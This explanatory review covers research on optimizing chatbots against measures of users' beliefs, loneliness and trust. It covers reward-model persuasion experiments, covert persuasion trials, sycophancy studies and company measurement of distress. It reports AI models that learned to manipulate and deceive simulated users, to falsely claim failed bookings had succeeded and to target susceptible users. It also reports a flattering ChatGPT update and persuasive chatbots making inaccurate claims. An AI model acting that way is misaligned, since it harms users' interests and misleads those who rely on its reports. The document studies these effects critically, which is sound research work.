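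A second AI evaluator not used in the training would help, but it might make the same mistakes as the first. When Lin had each rater pick out the same number of people as the questionnaire did, the raters disagreed with one another on 18% of participants and with the questionnaire on 24%, so they shared some of their errors.

Asking users directly with a questionnaire would be a better check. If the questionnaire identified dependence correctly, a little over 100 responses from before the training and as many from afterwards would usually be enough to tell whether the rate of dependence had fallen from 10% to 1.3% or stayed the same. The company would have to keep those responses out of the training, because a chatbot rewarded for good questionnaire results could learn to influence how people answer.

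## Experiments on belief change

Hackenburg and colleagues used a program to choose a chatbot's replies by how much each was predicted to change a person's mind. Their experiments are the clearest test so far of whether people can optimize a mental state once they can measure it. The program made chatbots more persuasive, but only slightly when the underlying AI model was already persuasive. Later experiments show that the methods that change opinions best are not the best at getting people to act, that a chatbot has few chances to persuade anyone in everyday use, and that most of the change in opinion fades within months.

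### How the researchers measured persuasion

Between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 people discussed British politics with 19 AI models in three experiments. Some took part more than once, bringing the total number of participations to 76,977. The researchers assigned each participant one of 707 political positions and told the model to persuade the participant of it without revealing this aim. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

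Participants answered three questions about the position before and after the conversation, each on a scale from 0 to 100. One position was that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. Participants rated how strongly they supported this policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The "bad idea" answer counts in reverse, so someone who answered 40, 70 and 35 would score (40 + 30 + 35) / 3 = 35. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, such as cats or office work. Persuasion moved opinions about 9 points more on average than these chats did.

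A 200-word argument written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more.

### A score for every reply

The supplement to the paper explains how Hackenburg and colleagues turned these ratings into a reward model.

1. They took 56,283 conversations from the earliest experiment, each with the participant's ratings from before and after.
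2. They cut every conversation into partial versions: the opening exchange, the first two exchanges, the first three, and so on.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. The copy also had to predict the participant's next message and whether the participant would give the latest reply a thumbs-up. These extra tasks helped to stop it from memorizing the training data.
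4. In the later experiments, a chat model wrote 12 possible replies to each message from a new participant, or 20 in the final experiment.
5. The reward model scored all of them, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest score.

The new participants still filled in questionnaires, but only so that the researchers could check the result. The system used the text of the conversation and, for about half of the participants, their starting opinion and facts such as age and party. This measurement used to require two groups of paid volunteers, but a program could now compute it before the participant saw the reply.

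The table compares the reward model with other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. All figures are in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Effect without it | Added by it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, with open models that anyone can download | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model, with leading commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
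| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Using a reward model to choose replies raised the persuasive effect of one small open model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could therefore build highly persuasive systems. But the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the complete system was not small.

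With commercial models, the reward model had no effect in one experiment and added 0.8 points in the next. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models write 12 very similar replies, which would leave the reward model little to choose from. They also limited the reward model to replies that followed the same persuasion strategy, and expect that letting it choose between strategies would have had a larger effect.

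Telling the AI to use facts and evidence helped as much as the reward model did with open models. The researchers found this instruction by comparing ratings from people exposed to eight different strategies, so it also depended on measurement. But they had to make the comparison only once, and anyone can now copy the instruction for free. Much of the benefit of measuring belief change therefore came from averages over large groups, without a score for each reply.

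Personal information added less than half a point on average and never more than one point with any method tested. Apparently the same arguments work on most people. If so, a persuader gains much more from learning which messages work in general than from collecting data on each person, and limits on personal data would do little to stop persuaders from optimizing their messages this way.

### What the score left out

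The reward model predicted persuasion and did not reward accuracy. Using it with open models lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The instruction to use facts and evidence lowered accuracy more. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed it, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate an effect of 15.9 points for the conditions they expected to be most persuasive, with 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

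The AI was more persuasive when it made more checkable claims, with each additional claim adding about 0.3 points. False claims do not seem to have been the reason. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. The errors probably arose because a model that crams 25 claims into a short conversation gets more of them wrong, and nothing in the score rewarded the model for checking its facts. These results suggest that a developer could add accuracy to the score without losing much persuasive power, although the researchers did not try this.

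### Debaters, canvassers and real donations

Between October 2025 and May 2026, a follow-up project matched AI models against people who are unusually good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) arranged 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, without telling them whether their partner was a person or an AI. They used no reward model. In the contests over political opinions, the AI models followed the instruction that had worked best in the earlier experiments, which was to use facts and evidence.

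The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the political positions that everyone argued for, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | AI's lead over them |
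|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then returned to study the AI that had beaten them. They could see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by only 1.0 point, which may have been chance. So detailed measurements of their own persuasiveness did not help them much, at least over two four-hour sessions.

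Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked better. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The AI's lead therefore seems to come from how many arguments it makes, which is easier to exploit in typed conversation. The canvassers might have done better on a doorstep, where they could use their voices and faces.

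Participants' sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading AI models in survey experiments with 19,145 responses and found them more persuasive than standard political campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive, and xAI's Grok was the least.

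All these results rest on what people said they thought, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested whether the AI could persuade people to give away money. They gave each of 2,888 participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI by 21 pence, compared with a conversation about something unrelated. The AI had instructions to explain what donations achieve, an approach that had worked in an earlier experiment with petitions.

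### Changing opinions and getting people to act

That earlier experiment was one of two in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, which involved 14,779 British adults. After talking with an AI, participants could visit a website and sign a real petition, such as one against facial recognition or for protecting trees, with their name and email address. Only those who completed every step counted as signing. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a neutral conversation.

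The researchers also asked how strongly participants supported the petition, which let them test whether the methods that changed opinions most also won the most signatures. They found no sign of this. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they may appear, because one is calculated across only 15 conditions and the other across only eight strategies, not across thousands of people. The result from 15 conditions is consistent with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, and the result from eight strategies is consistent with an even wider range. Random error in each condition's estimate also pulls the correlations toward zero.

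The results for particular strategies are more convincing because each strategy in the second experiment had about 1,000 participants. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how to act and 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. In both experiments, opinions changed more in conditions where people felt they had learned more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but those conditions did not produce more signatures.

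The two effects also appeared in different people. Opinions moved mostly among people who did not already support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A reward model for belief change would therefore be a poor target for an organization collecting signatures, because it would give little reward for contacting people who already agree, even though they may need only a reminder to sign.

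Such an organization could count signatures instead. A website records them automatically, without a questionnaire, so they are easier to measure than opinions. If about half of all visitors sign, an experiment needs roughly 10,000 people per group to detect a difference of two percentage points between versions of a chatbot, which a large campaign could manage. The difficulty of measuring belief therefore offers little protection against someone who wants only a signature or a donation and can record it immediately. The researchers did not train a reward model on signatures, so nobody knows how much more such training could increase the number of signatures.

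### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose a topic and paid people to discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the features of a commercial product, including web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups.

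For 1,422 people, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot was to raise the subject only when it fit the conversation, such as after a question about jobs or taxes, and to spend no more than a sentence or two on it. Everyone else used the same chatbot without the instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of them to have one conversation, at the end of the eight weeks, with an AI that openly argued against their view, and about 510 did.

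The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimated that in a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error on the covert chatbot's effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true shift may have been zero.

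One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. A paid experiment guarantees the first step. In the covert trial, the chatbot had reached only a third of its targets after five weeks, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% of the targets never saw any mention of basic income.

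Even among people whom the chatbot did reach, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. This is probably because a passing remark is weaker than a proper argument. Covert conversations that mentioned basic income typically contained 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open ones. In a separate test before the main trial, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a similar hidden instruction to praise it. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden instruction can therefore work reasonably well when people are discussing the relevant subject.

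The covert persuasion was still partly noticeable. Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as everyone else. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people but would also be easier to catch.

The researchers paid users for holding at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, so a real product might have even less effect than the trial found. But they also deliberately kept the instruction mild and did not train the AI models to persuade, so a product designed to persuade might have more.

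They also did not optimize for belief change. Before the eight weeks began, they refined the instruction so that the chatbot would mention basic income often and naturally, and they did not edit it afterwards. The trial therefore shows how well covert persuasion works without feedback. A company that wanted to add feedback would have trouble detecting whether its changes helped. Suppose a new instruction was 50% more effective, raising the effect from 0.034 to 0.051 standard deviations. At the precision Velez and colleagues achieved with 2,566 respondents, the company would need about 22,500 people to detect the improvement reliably, all of them answering repeated questions about basic income. A large company has enough users for this, but so many questions about one policy might make them suspicious.

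### Lasting belief and everyday action

Hackenburg and colleagues trained the reward model on ratings that participants gave minutes after a conversation. In the experiment that supplied those ratings, less than half of the effect remained a month later. They did not repeat the one-month follow-up after introducing the reward model, so nobody knows whether the extra 2.3 points lasted.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited longer, asking 2,782 participants about the same political positions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it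 the participants donated.

The 1.9 points are good evidence that some people really changed their minds, since few would keep up a polite answer for months. The other 11 points are harder to interpret, because participants may have changed their minds and then drifted back, or they may have said they agreed because they had just spent 15 minutes hearing one side. A reward model trained on immediate ratings would reward a reply equally in either case.

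To optimize lasting belief, a persuader would have to train on the later ratings, where the effect is about 15% of its original size. If the differences between persuasion methods shrink by the same proportion, detecting them takes about 46 times as many people. The persuader must also wait months for each result and find the participants again, whereas the reward model scored a dozen replies while the participant waited for an answer. Lasting belief is therefore still hard to measure in ways that hold an optimizer back. The new instrument measures the opinion people state right after a conversation they were paid to have.

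Everyday action is hard to measure for a different reason. A program can record a signature or donation made on a linked website a minute after the conversation. It usually cannot record what people do later and elsewhere, such as what they tell friends or whether they turn up at a protest. Because ballots are secret, no campaign can train a chatbot on how the people it talked to actually voted.

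## Experiments and user studies on loneliness and trust

Researchers have used a program to choose a chatbot's replies by their predicted effect on belief, but the main published trials on loneliness and trust have not chosen replies this way. In these trials, researchers vary how warm, flattering or agreeable a chatbot is and then question its users. People often feel better after talking to a pleasing chatbot and become more willing to take its advice, but researchers have found little lasting relief from loneliness.

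### What the ChatGPT trial shows about cause

In the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation. Some people talked about whatever they liked, some received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others received impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped technology. At the start, participants' loneliness averaged 2.22 on the 1-to-4 version of the eight-item scale.

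Only some of the results show what the chatbot caused.

| Result | Basis of the comparison | Does it show cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Voice users chatted for longer than people who typed | Random assignment | Yes |
| Voice users ended slightly less lonely at equal time of use | Random assignment, adjusted for time | Partly |
| People with personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those with free choice, at equal time of use | Random assignment, adjusted for time | Partly |
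| Average loneliness fell slightly in four weeks | The same people before and after | No |
| People who chatted for longer ended lonelier and socialized less | Participants' own choices | No |

Adjusting for time is a problem because the voice changed how long people talked. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was a keener user than most in the text group, while someone who spoke to the engaging voice for six minutes was about average. The adjustment compares these two people, which partly undoes the random assignment. The differences in loneliness were also tiny, at about 0.05 standard deviations or less.

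The overall fall in loneliness is even harder to interpret because everyone in the trial used a chatbot. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the change of season could explain it.

### Relief that fades

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found in experiments that chatting with an AI companion clearly reduced loneliness in the short term. It helped more than watching videos and about as much as talking with a human.

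UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 first-semester university students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among the students who texted another person.

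In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how different levels of warmth in a language model affect its users. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, that accompanies relationship-seeking behavior such as joking, claiming to have feelings or showing interest in the user. Adding this pattern while the model writes makes it warmer, and subtracting it makes it colder. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked with one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday.

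After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The warm versions also put people in a slightly better mood, but this benefit faded too. Kirk and colleagues combined the eight-item loneliness scale with a measure of social ties and detected no effect of warmth on the combined score after four weeks. The estimated benefit was 0.04 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of −0.02 to 0.10.

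Attachment to the chatbot did not fade in the same way. Users of the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and more interest in future AI companionship. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one.

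On a warmth scale from −1 (coldest) to 1 (warmest), people found a chatbot set to 0.5 the most engaging, and that setting also produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues place the median model released in 2025 at about 0.28. If a company kept making its chatbot a little warmer for as long as users preferred the change, it would probably stop near the setting that creates the most attachment, even if it never measured attachment.

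### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid people to stop using AI assistants. The 625 participants were Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That group also met more people in person, and some members said they asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so a chatbot may reduce contact between people even if nobody treats it as a companion.

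The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial, at 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a final survey. This is somewhat puzzling, because usage records shared by 326 people showed no significant difference between the groups by then. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI, and those who believed that AI isolates people might have reported feeling better without it.

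If heavy use causes loneliness, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found no sign of this, although people who had been using ChatGPT for longer did benefit more. This is some evidence that the link between minutes of use and loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial is not causal, but it is not decisive because Zhao and colleagues relied on participants' own estimates of daily use and excluded light users.

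### Character.AI users

Character.AI is a service on which people talk with invented characters, including friends, romantic partners and therapists. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use the service. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot.

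Users who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than other users and tended to have fewer close friends and relatives. Stanford University announced the study under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which overstates the evidence. The researchers surveyed each person once, so unhappy people may have been more likely to seek companionship. Only one of the six items in their well-being measure was about loneliness.

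Among people who used Character.AI for reasons other than companionship, heavier users reported higher well-being, with a coefficient of 0.30. For people seeking companionship, the model lowers that coefficient by 0.31, to almost exactly zero. Heavy users who wanted companionship therefore reported about the same well-being as light users who wanted it.

A year later, many of the same researchers published a follow-up, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Of 1,182 people in the original group, 439 answered a second survey after an average of 12 months. In that survey, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But all three measurements come from the same survey, so it is hard to tell what came first. For example, people may turn to chatbots after losing touch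 with friends.

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another year-long study, of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and this use predicted more loneliness later. Repeated surveys give better evidence of which came first than a single survey does, but a divorce or a move to a new city could still cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

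### How loneliness can fall every evening and rise over months

A chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening and still increase it over time. In an invented example, someone starts at 2.2 on the 1-to-4 loneliness scale, and each evening's chat lowers their score by 0.3 until the next morning. The chats also replace a little contact with other people, which raises the person's usual score by 0.005 a day. After 100 days, their usual score is 2.7. A chat still lowers it by 0.3, but only to 2.4, so even after chatting they are lonelier than before they first used the chatbot.

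A product team that asked about loneliness before and after each conversation would record the same relief on all 100 evenings, and would see a loyal customer who came back every day. Comparing two versions of the chatbot would not reveal the problem if both replaced the same amount of human contact. The team would need to compare users with people who were not using the chatbot at all, but a company has little reason to pay its customers to stop using its product.

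This explanation is better supported in some parts than in others. Several experiments show the immediate relief from loneliness. The evidence that chatbots displace human contact comes mainly from one trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks. The evidence that loneliness rises over months comes from surveys without random assignment, so the long-term rise is plausible but unproven.

A chatbot might also make people less happy with their friends without reducing the time they spend together. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a chatbot that agreed with them, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. The people with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters in three weeks. Those with the agreeable chatbot spent as much time with other people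 as those with the neutral one, but were less satisfied with their real-world social contact, rating it 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which may have made those people seem less understanding by comparison.

### Flattery, friendliness and trust

A flattering chatbot usually both praises users and agrees with them, so Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated the two behaviors. They had 224 American adults discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Two versions took the participant's side, giving supporters only the benefits and skeptics only the risks, while the other two always presented both. Within each pair, one version praised the participant and the other kept a neutral, professional tone.

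Participants then rated on seven-point scales how authentic the chatbot seemed, how competent and reliable it was, how emotionally attached to it they felt, and whether they would use it again. These were the average ratings for authenticity:

| Tone | Takes the user's side | Presents both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Taking the user's side made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and the praising chatbot less so. People may have read praise and agreement together as an attempt to win them over. Sun and Wang's statistical model suggests that these impressions affected trust, but the evidence for this is a correlation between ratings in the same questionnaire. The experiment was also fairly small, and participants hardly noticed the difference in tone, rating the praising versions 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral versions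 4.81.

If the result holds, a chatbot trained to raise trust would learn to agree with people without flattering them. That agreement would be harder to notice than gushing praise, both for users and for the classifiers that search chat logs for emotional cues. It would also make people trust a one-sided account more than a balanced one.

Longer experiments also found that people value agreement for reasons other than the quality of the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. People who used the agreeable chatbot found the conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral one did, and were more inclined to act on its advice. By the end, they were nearly as willing to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. But its advice was more self-focused, and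 its users showed no gain in intellectual humility.

In a separate test, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also found that people trusted an agreeable chatbot more, even though it left them less willing to make amends after a personal conflict.

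Personal dilemmas rarely have a correct answer, so these experiments could not score the advice for accuracy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) used questions with known answers and found that models trained to sound warmer made more mistakes. It did not test whether people trusted those models more. Together, the experiments suggest that training for friendliness could raise trust while lowering accuracy. Testing this directly would require measuring both in the same conversations.

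### Training on approval

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance how the chatbot would behave. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues instead studied behavior that resulted from training. They trained language models to get good ratings from users simulated by other language models, in settings that included therapy-like conversations and booking travel.

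The models learned to manipulate and deceive: some encouraged users' harmful habits, and some claimed that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate those users while treating everyone else properly. A company that looked at average behavior could easily have missed the manipulation. Using another AI to filter out bad conversations before training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

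Later experiments with people support part of this result. Most people prefer an agreeable chatbot, so training on their ratings would reward agreement. OpenAI's overly agreeable ChatGPT update of April 2025 suggests this can happen in a real product. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on users' quick reactions may explain the trend, but companies may also have made their chatbots warmer on purpose.

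The experiments with people used chatbots with fixed instructions, so they could not test whether a chatbot would learn to single out susceptible users for manipulation. But they suggest that the problem extends beyond a small vulnerable group. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects of a chatbot agreeing with users were concentrated in people who had weak social ties or already trusted AI.

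Williams and colleagues optimized for user approval, which is only a proxy for trust and an even weaker one for relief from loneliness. A user may approve of a reply because it is funny or helps them avoid a difficult phone call.

### The missing experiment

Mitchell and colleagues proposed training chatbots on estimates of users' psychological states but did not build such a system. There appears to be no published trial in which researchers trained a chatbot on a validated loneliness or trust score and followed its users for months. A company could have run one privately.

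A trial for loneliness could randomly assign people to four groups:

- no chatbot
- a chatbot trained to lower users' scores on the eight-item loneliness scale
- a chatbot trained to make conversations longer
- a chatbot trained to make conversations longer that also receives an up-to-date estimate of each user's loneliness

Comparing the last two groups would directly test whether being hard to measure protects people, because the chatbots would have the same goal and differ only in what they could observe. Researchers would have to judge the results by measures not used in training, such as time spent with other people, reports from friends and a different loneliness questionnaire. They should also repeat those measurements after taking the chatbots away.

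| Result after six months | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The chatbot with loneliness estimates gets longer conversations and leaves its users lonelier than the one without | Better measurement does enable harm |
| Users of both chatbots trained for longer conversations end equally lonely | The lack of a loneliness measure was giving these users little protection |
| The chatbot trained on the loneliness scale improves scores on that scale and nothing else | Users learned to answer differently, as Goodhart's law would predict |
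| The chatbot trained on the loneliness scale improves every measure, and the gains last after it is gone | Optimizing loneliness directly can help people |

The trial would be expensive. Detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations with a single final questionnaire takes about 1,600 people per group, or 6,400 in all. If participants dropped out at the same rate as in the one-year follow-up of Character.AI users, researchers would need to start with about 17,000. They would also need to monitor participants and stop the trial early if a group was clearly getting lonelier.

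A trial on trust would need to record what people do with good and bad advice. Suppose a chatbot is right 80 times in 100, and its users follow 60% of its advice, right or wrong. They act on 48 correct answers and 12 wrong ones. If training the chatbot on a trust score raised the share they follow to 90%, they would act on 72 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, which might well be an improvement overall. But if the same training also made the chatbot more agreeable and right only 70 times in 100, they would act on 63 correct answers and 27 wrong ones. The trust questionnaire could give the same high score in both cases. The best evidence against this kind of harm would be that users followed more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice.

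## What companies measure in deployed products

Companies already train chatbots on their users' reactions, and some also track signs of distress and dependence. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Their accounts of their own failures are fairly credible, since they have little reason to invent them, but their reports of progress deserve more caution. A patent application shows only that someone thought an idea was worth protecting.

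### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like the high-scoring ones. These signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

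Adding a new signal can make training favor flattery even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose a flattering reply scores 2 points lower than an honest one on the main signal but 5 points higher on user ratings. If user ratings carry 20% of the weight, the honest reply scores 0.6 points higher overall (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5). If they carry 30%, the flattering reply scores 0.1 points higher, so training begins to favor it.

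OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the release, and lacked others:

| Evidence | What it showed | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good results | Favored release |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the update | Favored release, and settled the matter |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off | OpenAI overruled them |
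| Test for flattery | OpenAI had none in its release process | None |
| Measures of emotional reliance | Used only in research | None |

In such trials, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so how people use a new version can affect whether OpenAI releases it to everyone.

OpenAI's account of the order of events is credible because it makes the company look bad. The explanation of causes is weaker, since OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not publish figures on how much each change contributed. The same update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data.

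This failure was only partly due to the difficulty of measurement. OpenAI's researchers had already run classifiers for emotional dependence on millions of conversations, but nobody used them to decide whether to release a new model. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when the company cannot measure those problems precisely and the user trials look good.

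### What a thumbs-up rewards

Ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, show a similar bias. *Who's in Charge?*, whose authors include two Anthropic employees, looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user left moral judgments or important personal decisions to the chatbot. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average.

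The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. Users who had acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it, gave ratings far below average. Someone who regrets damaging a friendship may therefore give a thumbs-down, but someone who now wrongly believes that the neighbors are spying on them, and is grateful to the chatbot for confirming it, is unlikely to.

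This comparison does not show that users would have rated a more careful reply lower, because each user rated only the conversation they had. Users who give ratings may also differ from those who don't.

Companies usually supplement raw ratings with preference models, which are reward models that predict which of several replies people would prefer. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to choose among the answers. The share of disempowering replies changed little when the model had more answers to choose from, so it neither reproduced users' apparent preference for such replies nor corrected for it. The researchers suggest adding empowerment to the training signal, which would turn their measurement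 into a target.

### How common distress and dependence are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress or unusual attachment to the chatbot. To make these estimates, the company wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like and how ChatGPT should respond, and had outside clinicians review its definitions.

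The researchers analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small AI model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of seven scales, including attachment, reliance and vulnerability.

| What the company looked for | Counted among | Rate |
|---|---|---|
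| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly users | 0.07% |
| Severe vulnerability in a Claude user | Conversations | About 0.3% |
| Severe potential to distort a Claude user's beliefs | Conversations | 0.076% |
| Signs that a Claude user had adopted a distorted belief | Conversations | 0.048% |

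The rates for the two chatbots are not comparable, because one company counted people and the other counted conversations. Even within OpenAI's own figures, the rate differs fivefold depending on what is counted, with signs of attachment appearing among 0.15% of users but in 0.03% of messages. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in 2025, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

Such rare cases are hard to count. Suppose 1,500 people in a million are unusually attached to a chatbot, and a classifier catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,200 people correctly and almost 10,000 incorrectly. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

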